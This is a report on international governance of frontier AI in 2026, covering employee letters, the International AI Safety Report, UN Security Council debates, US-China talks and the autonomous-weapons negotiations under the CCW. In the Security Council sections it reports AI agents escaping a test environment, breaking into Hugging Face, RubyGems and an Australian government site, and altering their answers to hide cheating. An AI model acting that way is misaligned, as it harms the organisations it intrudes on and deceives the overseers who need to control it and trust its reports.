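On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that companies were close to automating AI research, that AI could then advance faster than humans could control it, and that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* stressed that the employees did not ask for a pause. Their comments showed that they disagreed about what should happen next.

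A copy of the list made on the first day, in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the total soon passed 1,200, with signatories from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and elsewhere. Amodei signed. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, in a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi. The letter was therefore not simply a revolt by staff against their employers.

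The letter's effect is hard to isolate because, a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Altman then said that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The leaders behind September's Norwegian-Finnish call mentioned incidents of this kind and could have acted on those without the letter. The clearest echo of the letter came in September, when the lawmakers behind three American state laws on frontier AI urged companies to join "coordinated initiatives to pace the frontier" in their own letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026). The shared wording suggests influence but doesn't prove it, and the lawmakers were addressing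 companies rather than multilateral bodies.

The employees had asked the US government for help, but it took the opposite position. Trump told the General Assembly that month, speaking of AI, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", Xinhua reported. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Call in November, but the Call's reported commitments do not include a mechanism for slowing development across companies.

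### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley wanted a shared account of the science before making further decisions. The United Kingdom, as host, commissioned Bengio to produce it. Bengio's team released an interim version in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The second edition came out in February 2026, before the New Delhi summit.

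The rules give Bengio, as chair, considerable power. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair appoints the writers and has the final say on scope and wording. Governments and international organisations nominate the members of an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. If the members cannot agree, the chair decides, and they may ask for their objections to appear in a footnote or appendix. A government can therefore record its dissent but cannot veto a sentence, whereas it can veto one in the summary of an IPCC report.

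More than 30 people wrote *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the report's second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), and outside specialists reviewed early chapters. The combined draft then went to the advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, to about 30 civil society organisations and to 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to the report, the writers had full discretion over the content and used reviewers' comments "where appropriate". They make no policy recommendations.

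Thirty countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated advisers for the first edition (Bengio, 2025, *International AI Safety Report*). Many nominees are officials or academics, but governments can choose anyone. In a July 2025 list (UK government, *International AI Safety Report*), Japan's nominee was Sony's chief technology officer, the UN's was Gill, and the United States' was a lawyer from its Commerce Department. Twenty-nine countries and the same three organisations made nominations for the second edition, but the United States did not (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). It also declined to back the report. This could not stop publication, because the chair controls the text, but the report lost the endorsement of the government best placed to act on it.

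Britain also pays for much of the administration. Nine of the 14 secretariat staff named in the 2026 edition work for Britain's AI Security Institute, and the other five work for Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded. Britain agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they find a permanent international home for it (UK government, 2025).

The 2026 International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's Scientific Panel. This left more room for extreme risks, including about seven pages on biological and chemical weapons, far more than the Panel gave them in its first report. The safety report may have been a model for the Panel, especially since Bengio leads both, but the IPCC had established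 much of the format decades earlier.

### Do a few donors and companies decide which risks governments see?

Critics argue that wealthy donors and AI companies have pushed speculative disasters ahead of harms that already affect people. Soon after the 2023 pause letter, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written an influential paper on language models, said that talk of powerful future minds distracted from exploited workers, stolen data and the concentration of power in a few companies. In 2026 President Lula of Brazil complained to the General Assembly that a handful of companies were running "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel, Xinhua reported.

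The best evidence for the criticism is that the same people often appear as donors, investors and advisers. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first major funding round in 2021 and later sat on Guterres's AI advisory body. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also invested early in Anthropic. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are the main funders of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. It has funded the Center for AI Safety and research groups such as Epoch AI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, whose staff helped write the 2026 safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, advises the AI companies xAI and Scale AI.

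Executives have direct access too. They have briefed the Security Council, and in June 2026 they joined heads of government at the G7 leaders' table in Évian, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. The pool of donors may soon grow, but the new money would come from the same industry. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, many of them about to become extremely rich, were looking for causes to support.

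Defenders can answer that access has not given these donors and companies control over the results. States gave the Scientific Panel a mandate that covers opportunities and development as much as danger. The advisory body that included Tallinn and a Google executive did not recommend an international AI agency, and it also included Abeba Birhane, a prominent critic of AI companies. Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report, and Sayash Kapoor, one of its writers, have argued together that AI is a "normal technology" and not a coming superintelligence. Some of the campaigns also go against the companies' interests. Most company leaders did not sign the pause letter, and enforceable red lines would limit what they could build. The source of a warning also does not determine whether it is true, and the break-in at Hugging Face was real regardless of who had paid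 for earlier research.

These replies are persuasive about outcomes, but less so about which questions reach governments. Donors decide which problems have full-time staff to write submissions and brief diplomatic missions, and a danger without such staff may never come up. But donors' preferences cannot explain why AI has overtaken engineered biology. Open Philanthropy has funded biosecurity work since the 2010s too, without producing nearly as much diplomatic attention. AI also had products that at least 700 million people used every week by early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, and companies whose leaders could get a meeting with a prime minister.

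## The Security Council and the split between the United States and China

Unlike the host of an AI summit, the Security Council can impose duties on every UN member, including those that object. It has held four formal meetings on AI since July 2023 without using that power. The United States and China, which host most of the world's AI computing power, each have a veto, and they disagree about whether there should be any global governance of AI.

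### How one member can put AI before the Council

The presidency of the fifteen-member Council rotates every month in English alphabetical order. The president plans the month's work with the other members and usually reserves one meeting, known as a signature event, for a subject of its own choice. South Korea chose AI for September 2025, when many leaders would be in New York for the General Assembly, according to *Overview* (2025), a forecast by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council. South Korean diplomats wrote the concept note that defined the debate. The group's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) listed Guterres, Bengio and Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at Stanford, as the expected briefers.

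South Korea raised AI under an existing agenda item, "Maintenance of international peace and security", so it did not have to persuade the Council to add AI to its list of subjects. France did the same a year later. TASS's *Russia’s permanent mission to UN warns of existential risks for humanity* reported that Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyansky, objected that it was too early for the Council to discuss AI. Permanent members cannot veto procedural decisions, so he made the objection at the meeting itself.

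The same freedom explains why such a meeting binds no one. At a briefing, invited experts and Council members make statements, and in an open debate other UN members speak too, but the Council does not vote on a text. Even a formal statement by the president on the Council's behalf needs the agreement of all fifteen members. Before imposing sanctions or other enforcement measures, the Council would have to determine under Article 39 of the UN Charter that a threat to the peace exists. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) describes the implications of AI for such decisions as underdeveloped. It adds that a dedicated agenda item or subsidiary body would require a consensus that the permanent members do not have.

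The Council has met on AI four times, counting the French meeting, but press reports give different impressions of the number. In September 2026, for example, a Reuters story published in The Business Times as *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* mentioned only the meetings of 2023 and 2024. It left out the South Korean debate, which ran over three days and could look like three meetings. Security Council Report's *October 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) shows that UN records treat the debate as one meeting, the 10,005th, with two "resumptions".

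| Date | Presidency | Chair | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Foreign Secretary James Cleverly | AI's risks and opportunities in general |
| 19 December 2024 | United States | Secretary of State Antony Blinken | Implications of AI for peace and security |
| 24–26 September 2025 | South Korea | President Lee Jae Myung | Implications of AI for peace and security, including how to reduce the risks |
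| 23 September 2026 | France | Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot | Safety risks of frontier AI |

The count excludes informal gatherings, such as "Arria-formula" meetings, which any Council member can host. Albania and the United Arab Emirates held one in December 2023 on AI and hate speech, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 2 September 2026 the Council also held an informal dialogue on using AI to prevent and resolve conflicts.

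The count also excludes wider debates on technology, such as the one Latvia convened on 24 November 2026 under the title "Conflict Resolution in an Era of Rapid Technological Change". Guterres named military use, disinformation and an "uncontrolled race" driven by commerce and rivalry between states as risks, according to Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*. India's ambassador was most worried about misuse by terrorists, as ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) reported. France had put loss of control before the Council two months earlier, but the emphasis was now back on technology in armed conflict, and Latvia had no mandate to continue the discussion France had begun.

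### What gave the French meeting its urgency

Much of the urgency came from the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Hugging Face's forensic timeline lists about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes software packages. Anthropic reported four cases in which its models reached outside systems during similar tests.

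The Scientific Panel published a brief on the Hugging Face intrusion as the General Assembly opened, although the list of briefs it planned in July had not included loss of control. Then, on the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website in June and accessed non-public files. The site held statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

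OpenAI and Hugging Face are both American companies, so the July intrusion was not obviously a matter for the Security Council. The Australian case was more clearly international, because an American company's system had entered a foreign government's system.

France's main argument for bringing AI within the Council's remit was that AI spreads dual-use expertise. Barrot, who was chairing, compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age and said the international community must now regulate AI as it had regulated the atom, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*.

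This reasoning is strongest for biological and chemical weapons. In resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, the Council required every state to take measures to keep such weapons from non-state groups, so addressing a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen would fit its existing work. Addressing an AI agent that breaks into a computer without being told to fits that work less easily. As the Center on International Cooperation points out, states designed the Council to respond to identifiable actors to whom it can attribute conduct.

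### What the four briefers asked for

Bengio told the ambassadors that the agents had escaped containment and changed their answers to hide cheating. "They took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human," he said. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He also rejected the companies' argument that competition gave them no choice. They had said they would slow down if they could, and he thought they could.

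He named three threats: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting system, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Stanciuc reported that he also called for frontier AI to be licensed. The Panel's reports are not allowed to prescribe policy, so its co-chair's proposals went well beyond what the Panel can publish.

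Sam Altman said that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He said companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. He also asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to share news of vulnerabilities.

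Dario Amodei, who spoke by video, thought the dangers of misuse and loss of control were too grave to leave to economy or telecommunications ministries. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted evaluation and verification systems so that states could check one another's commitments, along with common tests and a way to notify others of serious incidents. The ban would be narrow because the BWC already prohibits states from developing biological weapons by any means. It would probably affect mainly companies, if governments used it to set duties for those that build the models.

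Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, drew a different lesson from the July attack. He worried less about powerful AI itself than about its unequal distribution, which could leave defenders worse equipped than attackers and most companies and countries far behind a handful of leaders. Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. He proposed requiring companies to share full "agent traces", the step-by-step records of what an agent did, and argued for wider use of open-source AI. He also warned against science-fiction imagery and decisions based on fear.

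All four wanted incidents reported more openly. But Delangue's support for open models is hard to reconcile with the licensing and testing that others requested, because a regulator has no simple way to withdraw a model once anyone can download it.

### How governments replied

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted states to form a consensus-based global governance framework as soon as possible, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026). He accused "certain major Powers" of trying to keep their technological edge through monopoly, which observers took to mean the United States.

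British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband supported the companies' request for public oversight. In his *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026), he said that governments could not "outsource to private companies the first duty of government". He called for rigorous tests of frontier models, enough access for governments to judge what companies are doing, and stronger defences for when tests fail. He said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to work towards a single set of global principles and standards, but he did not ask the Council to adopt any.

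Russia objected to the Council as a forum. Its mission argued that Western countries dominate the Council and might use it to impose a self-interested approach, at the expense of more inclusive specialised bodies, according to RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026). Polyansky had made a similar case in 2025, even though he thought an AI race could threaten humanity's existence. He preferred forums such as the UN working group on information security and the expert group on autonomous weapons. Both include states outside the Council but work by consensus, so Russia can block decisions there too.

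On civilian AI, Russia favours discussions that include every UN member. Deputy Foreign Minister Alexander Alimov welcomed the Global Dialogue in July 2026, saying that only the UN could guarantee the sovereign equality of states and non-interference in their affairs, according to Sputnik's *Individual Countries, Companies Must Not Monopolize AI* (2026). In November Russia put forward its own General Assembly draft against the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). Russia's objection to monopolisation is partly a complaint about American dominance, but many developing countries share it.

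The Council meeting ended without an agreement or a common limit on the pace of development, RMF24 reported.

### The American case against global governance

The US argument starts from sovereignty. Kratsios told the Council that countries should keep control of their own AI policy rather than hand it to international organisations. In his view, a government answers to its citizens and has to protect their liberty and way of life, which an international regulator could not do.

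He also said, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," and wanted the UN to concentrate on sharing best practices so that each country could build its own expertise. The Scientific Panel found that many governments lack the technical staff to judge a developer's claims. A global regulator with the same shortage could easily write rules that miss the real dangers or require outdated tests.

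He also said that rapid progress was no reason to pause development "or to constrain it with new global governance structures", according to dpa-AFX. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States was well ahead of China and meant to stay ahead, and that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Some American supporters of faster development go further and regard losing the race to China as an existential danger to US power. From that point of view, a shared limit on the pace of development would be reckless unless the United States could verify that China was observing it.

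The United States was less wary of the UN in 2024, under President Joe Biden. That year it led one General Assembly resolution on AI, supported China's, and used its Council presidency in December to hold a meeting on the subject. The change of administration in January 2025 explains much of the shift. Even so, the 2024 resolutions created no regulator and left enforcement to governments, so they would pass most of Kratsios's test.

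US conduct since then is harder to reconcile with the argument about competence. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the members of the Scientific Panel, which only summarises research. If governments must understand AI before they govern it, a shared summary is an easy way to help them. American officials do share expertise elsewhere. Miliband said that Britain's AI Security Institute works "hand in glove" with the United States, so the United States seems to object more to UN bodies than to cooperation.

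The Australian incident shows a weakness in the argument about sovereignty. Australia can secure its websites and prosecute intruders, but it has little influence over how an American company tests agents in the United States. Leaving each government to regulate the developers on its own territory therefore protects American sovereignty better than it protects Australian sovereignty.

The argument about cost is strongest against Bengio's licences, which could delay a model's release, and weaker against incident reports and common tests. Altman told the Council that OpenAI had already chosen to slow its work over safety concerns, which suggests that even a company in the race can tolerate some delay.

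### China's case and its proposed organisation

Chinese officials present AI as a matter of equal access as much as danger. Fu told the Council that AI should not become a "rich countries' and rich people's game". He argued that blocs that push other countries to use their technology would hold back smaller states and create incompatible technical standards, which would itself endanger security. He called for open-source development, better emergency response, and technology companies that "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public".

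In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai. It would coordinate rules and standards and help developing countries obtain the technology, and China had Shanghai in mind for its headquarters. Li described global AI governance as fragmented and warned, much as Fu would a year later, that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. China already supports the UN's processes, but an organisation it founded and hosted would give it more say over membership, staff and priorities. States that feel shut out by American companies might accept that in return for access to the technology.

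Some of China's actions support what it says. At the Council's first meeting on AI, in 2023, China warned that the technology must not become a "runaway horse", as ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reported. China also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and voted for the Scientific Panel's members. At home, it regulates algorithms and training data and requires companies to label AI-generated content, whereas Trump has argued that the United States needs no new rules specific to AI.

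But China has been more willing to endorse general principles than specific commitments on safety. It did not join the ministers' statement in Seoul, and by late November 2026 it had signed neither the Norwegian-Finnish call nor the Paris Call. A framework "based on consensus" would also let China, like the United States, block any inspection it disliked.

China's support for open source raises a further difficulty because open models are very hard to protect from misuse, as the Scientific Panel found. These models do give poorer countries cheap access to AI, and Chinese developers gain users from them, as Hugging Face's choice of a defensive tool illustrated. But China would need to explain how its governance framework would deal with misuse, and Fu's reported remarks do not address this.

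### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

While their representatives argued in New York, the two governments were preparing a separate arrangement. Before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they had discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Trump received Xi at the White House on 24 September, the day after the Council meeting. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reported that Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

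On 25 September the US government announced an AI-incident channel and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a further exchange due by November, as Axios reported. Trump had adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI that week. The Chinese statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 for talks on AI, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 channel addresses a more immediate problem. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese government system, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation from the US government could stop them from retaliating. This would work only if the company told the US government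 promptly and Chinese officials believed the explanation.

The arrangement fits the American position, since Kratsios opposed global governance but not all diplomacy. It fits less well with China's criticism of exclusive clubs, although China can reasonably answer that two governments don't need other countries' permission to warn each other. Other countries would still have to learn of an incident some other way.

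### Whether the UN is the right place to begin

Three weeks before the Council met, James Lewis argued for starting elsewhere. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, a commentary for the Center for European Policy Analysis in Washington, Lewis (2026) argued that calls for an international agreement against AI-assisted biological weapons were disconnected from reality. He named three conditions for any serious agreement on AI: the parties must see the same danger, agree that it needs action, and be few in number. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 met the first condition for nuclear weapons, because American and Soviet leaders who remembered the Second World War had seen how close they had come to another world war.

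He argued that every additional participant makes agreement harder, so the UN, with its broad membership, is the wrong place to start talks. He also warned that letting company leaders take part as the equals of states could turn negotiations into seminars. But he did not recommend a two-power deal either, since Russia, Europe and perhaps India would want to be involved. He thought an agreement without China would have limited value, but that China might enter talks mainly to slow the United States down. In earlier arms talks, he wrote, China had proposed thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own.

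Events in September supported part of this. The Council heard four detailed sets of proposals and agreed on nothing, while the United States and China announced a channel within days. But Lewis had also written that China and Russia seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States, and less than a month later the judgement about China needed revising. The summit did not show that the two governments see the danger in the same way, since governments can want warning of an accident while disagreeing about how likely a catastrophe is.

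His objection to diffuse membership also applies better to the General Assembly than to the Security Council, which has only fifteen members, including the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council's problem is that any permanent member can block a decision. A smaller negotiation would face the same problem, because the United States or China could refuse to sign.

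Another doubt about the UN's suitability is whether it can act quickly enough. The Stimson Center observed after the 2025 debate that many of the UN's procedures date from the era of telegrams, while the threats it now faces move much faster. Frontier models changed considerably while states were still setting up the Scientific Panel.

Supporters of universal forums can answer that a bilateral negotiation excludes other countries that bear some of the risk. Even Australia, a close American ally, learned that an agent had reached its files. A country with weaker ties to the United States has even more reason to want a forum where it can demand an explanation. The Center on International Cooperation also sees a slower benefit in Council debates. When states repeatedly endorse an idea such as "meaningful human control", the opposite position becomes harder to defend, and the idea may eventually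 become part of customary law or a treaty.

That benefit depends on states repeating the same idea, but the United States and China have been repeating opposite ideas about frontier AI. The Center therefore suggests that the Council receive regular briefings on AI and consider it in its work on particular conflicts. Both steps require much less agreement than creating a new body. Even so, the Center expects the permanent members that develop military AI to resist regulating it.

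Lewis is probably right that binding limits on frontier AI would have to start with the governments that can enforce them on developers. Nuclear diplomacy suggests that this need not exclude the UN for long. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. Other states then obtained changes, including a commitment to negotiate on disarmament, before the General Assembly commended the treaty in 1968. As of September 2026, Washington and Beijing had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of incidents, but had not produced a draft for other states to amend.

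## Autonomous weapons and the rule of consensus

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014, longer than any other AI subject in arms control, but still have no binding rules specific to these weapons. The 1980 treaty has 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its parties decide by consensus. At their review conference in November 2026, a majority wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, but the parties agreed only to two more years of work on an "instrument" that may or may not be binding.

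### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The International Committee of the Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention (*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). A person activates the weapon, which then attacks when its sensors detect something that matches a target profile. The user may not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where.

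The definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on AI. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that a remotely operated drone is not autonomous if a human makes the targeting decisions, and that some autonomous weapons use no AI. Antipersonnel mines have had a degree of autonomy for decades. But AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain, which makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a mistake.

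The CCW's parties did not agree on their own description of autonomous weapons until September 2026. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired their expert group, explained at a meeting that it depends on what a system can do, not its makers' intended purpose, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. A weapon sent against a particular formation that a commander has identified appears to fall outside the description. A weapon falls within it if the commander specifies only a category of target, such as tanks, and the weapon works out which objects to attack.

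Existing law already requires armed forces using these weapons to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. The dispute is over whether those rules are enough.

### From the first talks to the elements of 2026

In May 2013, a month after the Stop Killer Robots campaign began, Christof Heyns, a UN expert on unlawful killings, urged states to suspend work on autonomous weapons. That November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts in May 2014. After two more meetings, they set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, open to all parties.

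In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, affirming that international humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. The principles are not binding and mostly restate existing law.

Two years later, at the Sixth Review Conference, the parties could agree on little more than recognising the principles again, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) counted 40 countries that wanted new law and named Russia, the United States, India and Israel as mainly responsible for preventing negotiations. A US proposal to spend two years on a voluntary code of conduct found little support. The parties settled on ten days of meetings in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate"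 possible measures.

In 2023 they gave the group a more specific task, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations document. In den Bosch circulated a "rolling text", which he revised after each round of comments, and the group spent 30 days of formal meetings on it over three years. Support for moving on to negotiations grew over that period. Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 42 states behind a joint statement in September 2025, and the peace organisation WILPF counted more than 70 by the end of the March 2026 session. These included 66 of the CCW's parties, just over half, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

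The group adopted its elements on 4 September 2026. Besides describing the weapons, states agreed that control and human judgement are needed to comply with the law of armed conflict, and they listed measures to reduce risks and preserve accountability. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all accepted the text. A week later, delegates described what it had taken to get their agreement, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

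Brazil's delegate said that every earlier version had referred to the reliability, predictability and traceability of the weapons, but the final one did not. Norway regretted that the final version did not require a human to authorise material changes to a weapon's mission or targets. Ireland regretted the loss of legal reviews after a system has been modified. The Red Cross had wanted bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, but neither remained in the final version. Austria said that a few delegations, which it did not name, had introduced some of the changes at the last minute.

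Governments interpret even the remaining text differently. Turkey stated before the adoption that "must" in the elements reflects only obligations a state already has, and that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Others regarded the text as a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding instrument.

### The Seventh Review Conference

Before the conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules to prevent or limit machines killing without human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. On the opening day, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the United States and Russia were expected to oppose negotiations on binding rules.

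Their objections differed. In September Russia's delegate said he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. He said each state should choose its own form of human control, and the expert group should remain "a forum for discussions". The American delegate was more open to developing a text, but wanted more time, more meetings, technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. In early October the United States suggested allowing five years, according to Exame's *Conferência da ONU sobre 'robôs assassinos' chega à reta final sem consenso* (2026).

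Russia halted the conference on its first morning by objecting to the participation of observers, including the European Union and civil society groups. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* reports that the objection prevented the parties from adopting an agenda, and that the president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, was still looking for a solution six hours later. A single state can block the conference in this way because the consensus rule applies to procedure as well as substance.

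Russia had done much the same before. Russia's objections to observers forced the parties to hold their 2023 annual meeting informally and negotiate the outcome behind closed doors, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia’s objections to civil society* (2024) describes a repeat in 2024. In 2025 the parties shortened the meeting, which lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will.

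A diplomat told AFP that by Friday 20 November only one delegation still actively opposed opening negotiations. The parties reached a compromise in the early hours of Saturday. Thöni explained that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The main terms changed as follows.

| Term | What supporters of a treaty wanted | Objection or counter-proposal | What the parties adopted |
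|---|---|---|---|
| Task | To "negotiate" | Some delegations rejected the word | To "elaborate" an instrument |
| Legal force | A binding protocol | The United States and Russia opposed one | The experts will make recommendations on this |
| Time | One year, according to campaign groups | Five years, according to the United States | Two years, ending in 2028 |
| Content | Specific bans and restrictions | Russia saw no need for new ones | The experts will discuss which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate |

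The change of verb matters less than the type of document requested. In 2019 the General Assembly told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a binding treaty. The CCW's parties specified only an instrument, so they could fulfil their mandate with a set of optional guidelines.

The opponents also compromised. Russia had wanted a forum for discussion but accepted a group with a text to write and a deadline. The United States accepted less than half the time it had suggested. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. But Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The procedural dispute also prevented the conference from reviewing how states were applying existing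 rules, which Nakamitsu regretted.

### Majorities in the General Assembly

The General Assembly can act on autonomous weapons without consensus because states can vote there. In December 2024 it adopted a resolution on the subject by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The resolution provided for a meeting in New York in May 2025, which officials from 96 countries attended, according to Human Rights Watch. Another resolution in 2025 had the support of 156 states.

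In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in the Assembly's First Committee calling for negotiations on rules. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and nine states abstained, including China. Three states had voted against in 2024, and the United States was not one of them. After the Geneva conference, the Red Cross urged states to find a way to act on the 163 states' call.

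At least 35 of the 163 states that supported the resolution are not parties to the CCW, which has only 128. A General Assembly process would therefore bring in countries that have no say in Geneva. But the vote overstates how many governments are ready to negotiate, because supporting a resolution takes little effort. Fewer than half as many states had committed to using the rolling text.

### Why the talks have stayed in Geneva

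The majority could start negotiations elsewhere, but has so far chosen to send the work back to the CCW. In the 2025 resolution, states called on the CCW's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiation". Many treaty supporters prefer the CCW because the main military powers take part in it. At the September meeting, South Africa asked for a clear negotiating mandate but warned against moving the talks because it thought this would deepen divisions. Brazil called the CCW the best path but said the work could not be postponed indefinitely.

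Russia can block any result in the CCW, and it insists on keeping discussion there, calling talks in other forums counterproductive. Other states stay partly because each new mandate has been a little more specific than the last, so leaving would always mean giving up a result that seemed close.

Panama questioned the value of repeating ten years of discussions and proposed cutting the group's meetings to five days a year unless its mandate improved. It also suggested exploring Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can call a conference on a new protocol. The 66 parties ready to negotiate would be just enough for a majority. However, the parties adopt protocols by consensus, so the majority could not adopt one over another party's objection.

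### How other treaties got around a veto

Campaigners against landmines met the same obstacle in 1996, when the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign one. Austria drafted the text, and supporters completed it in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for the Korean peninsula, and withdrew when it did not get them. In December, 122 states signed the treaty.

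Norway followed this example after a CCW conference in November 2006 failed to agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area. It invited willing states to Oslo three months later, and 107 states adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008. In both cases a government took responsibility for the process, set an early date and invited states that already shared the aim. Opponents could stay away or argue for changes, but they could not stop the other states from adopting a treaty.

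Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference in March 2013. Its supporters then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by vote within a week.
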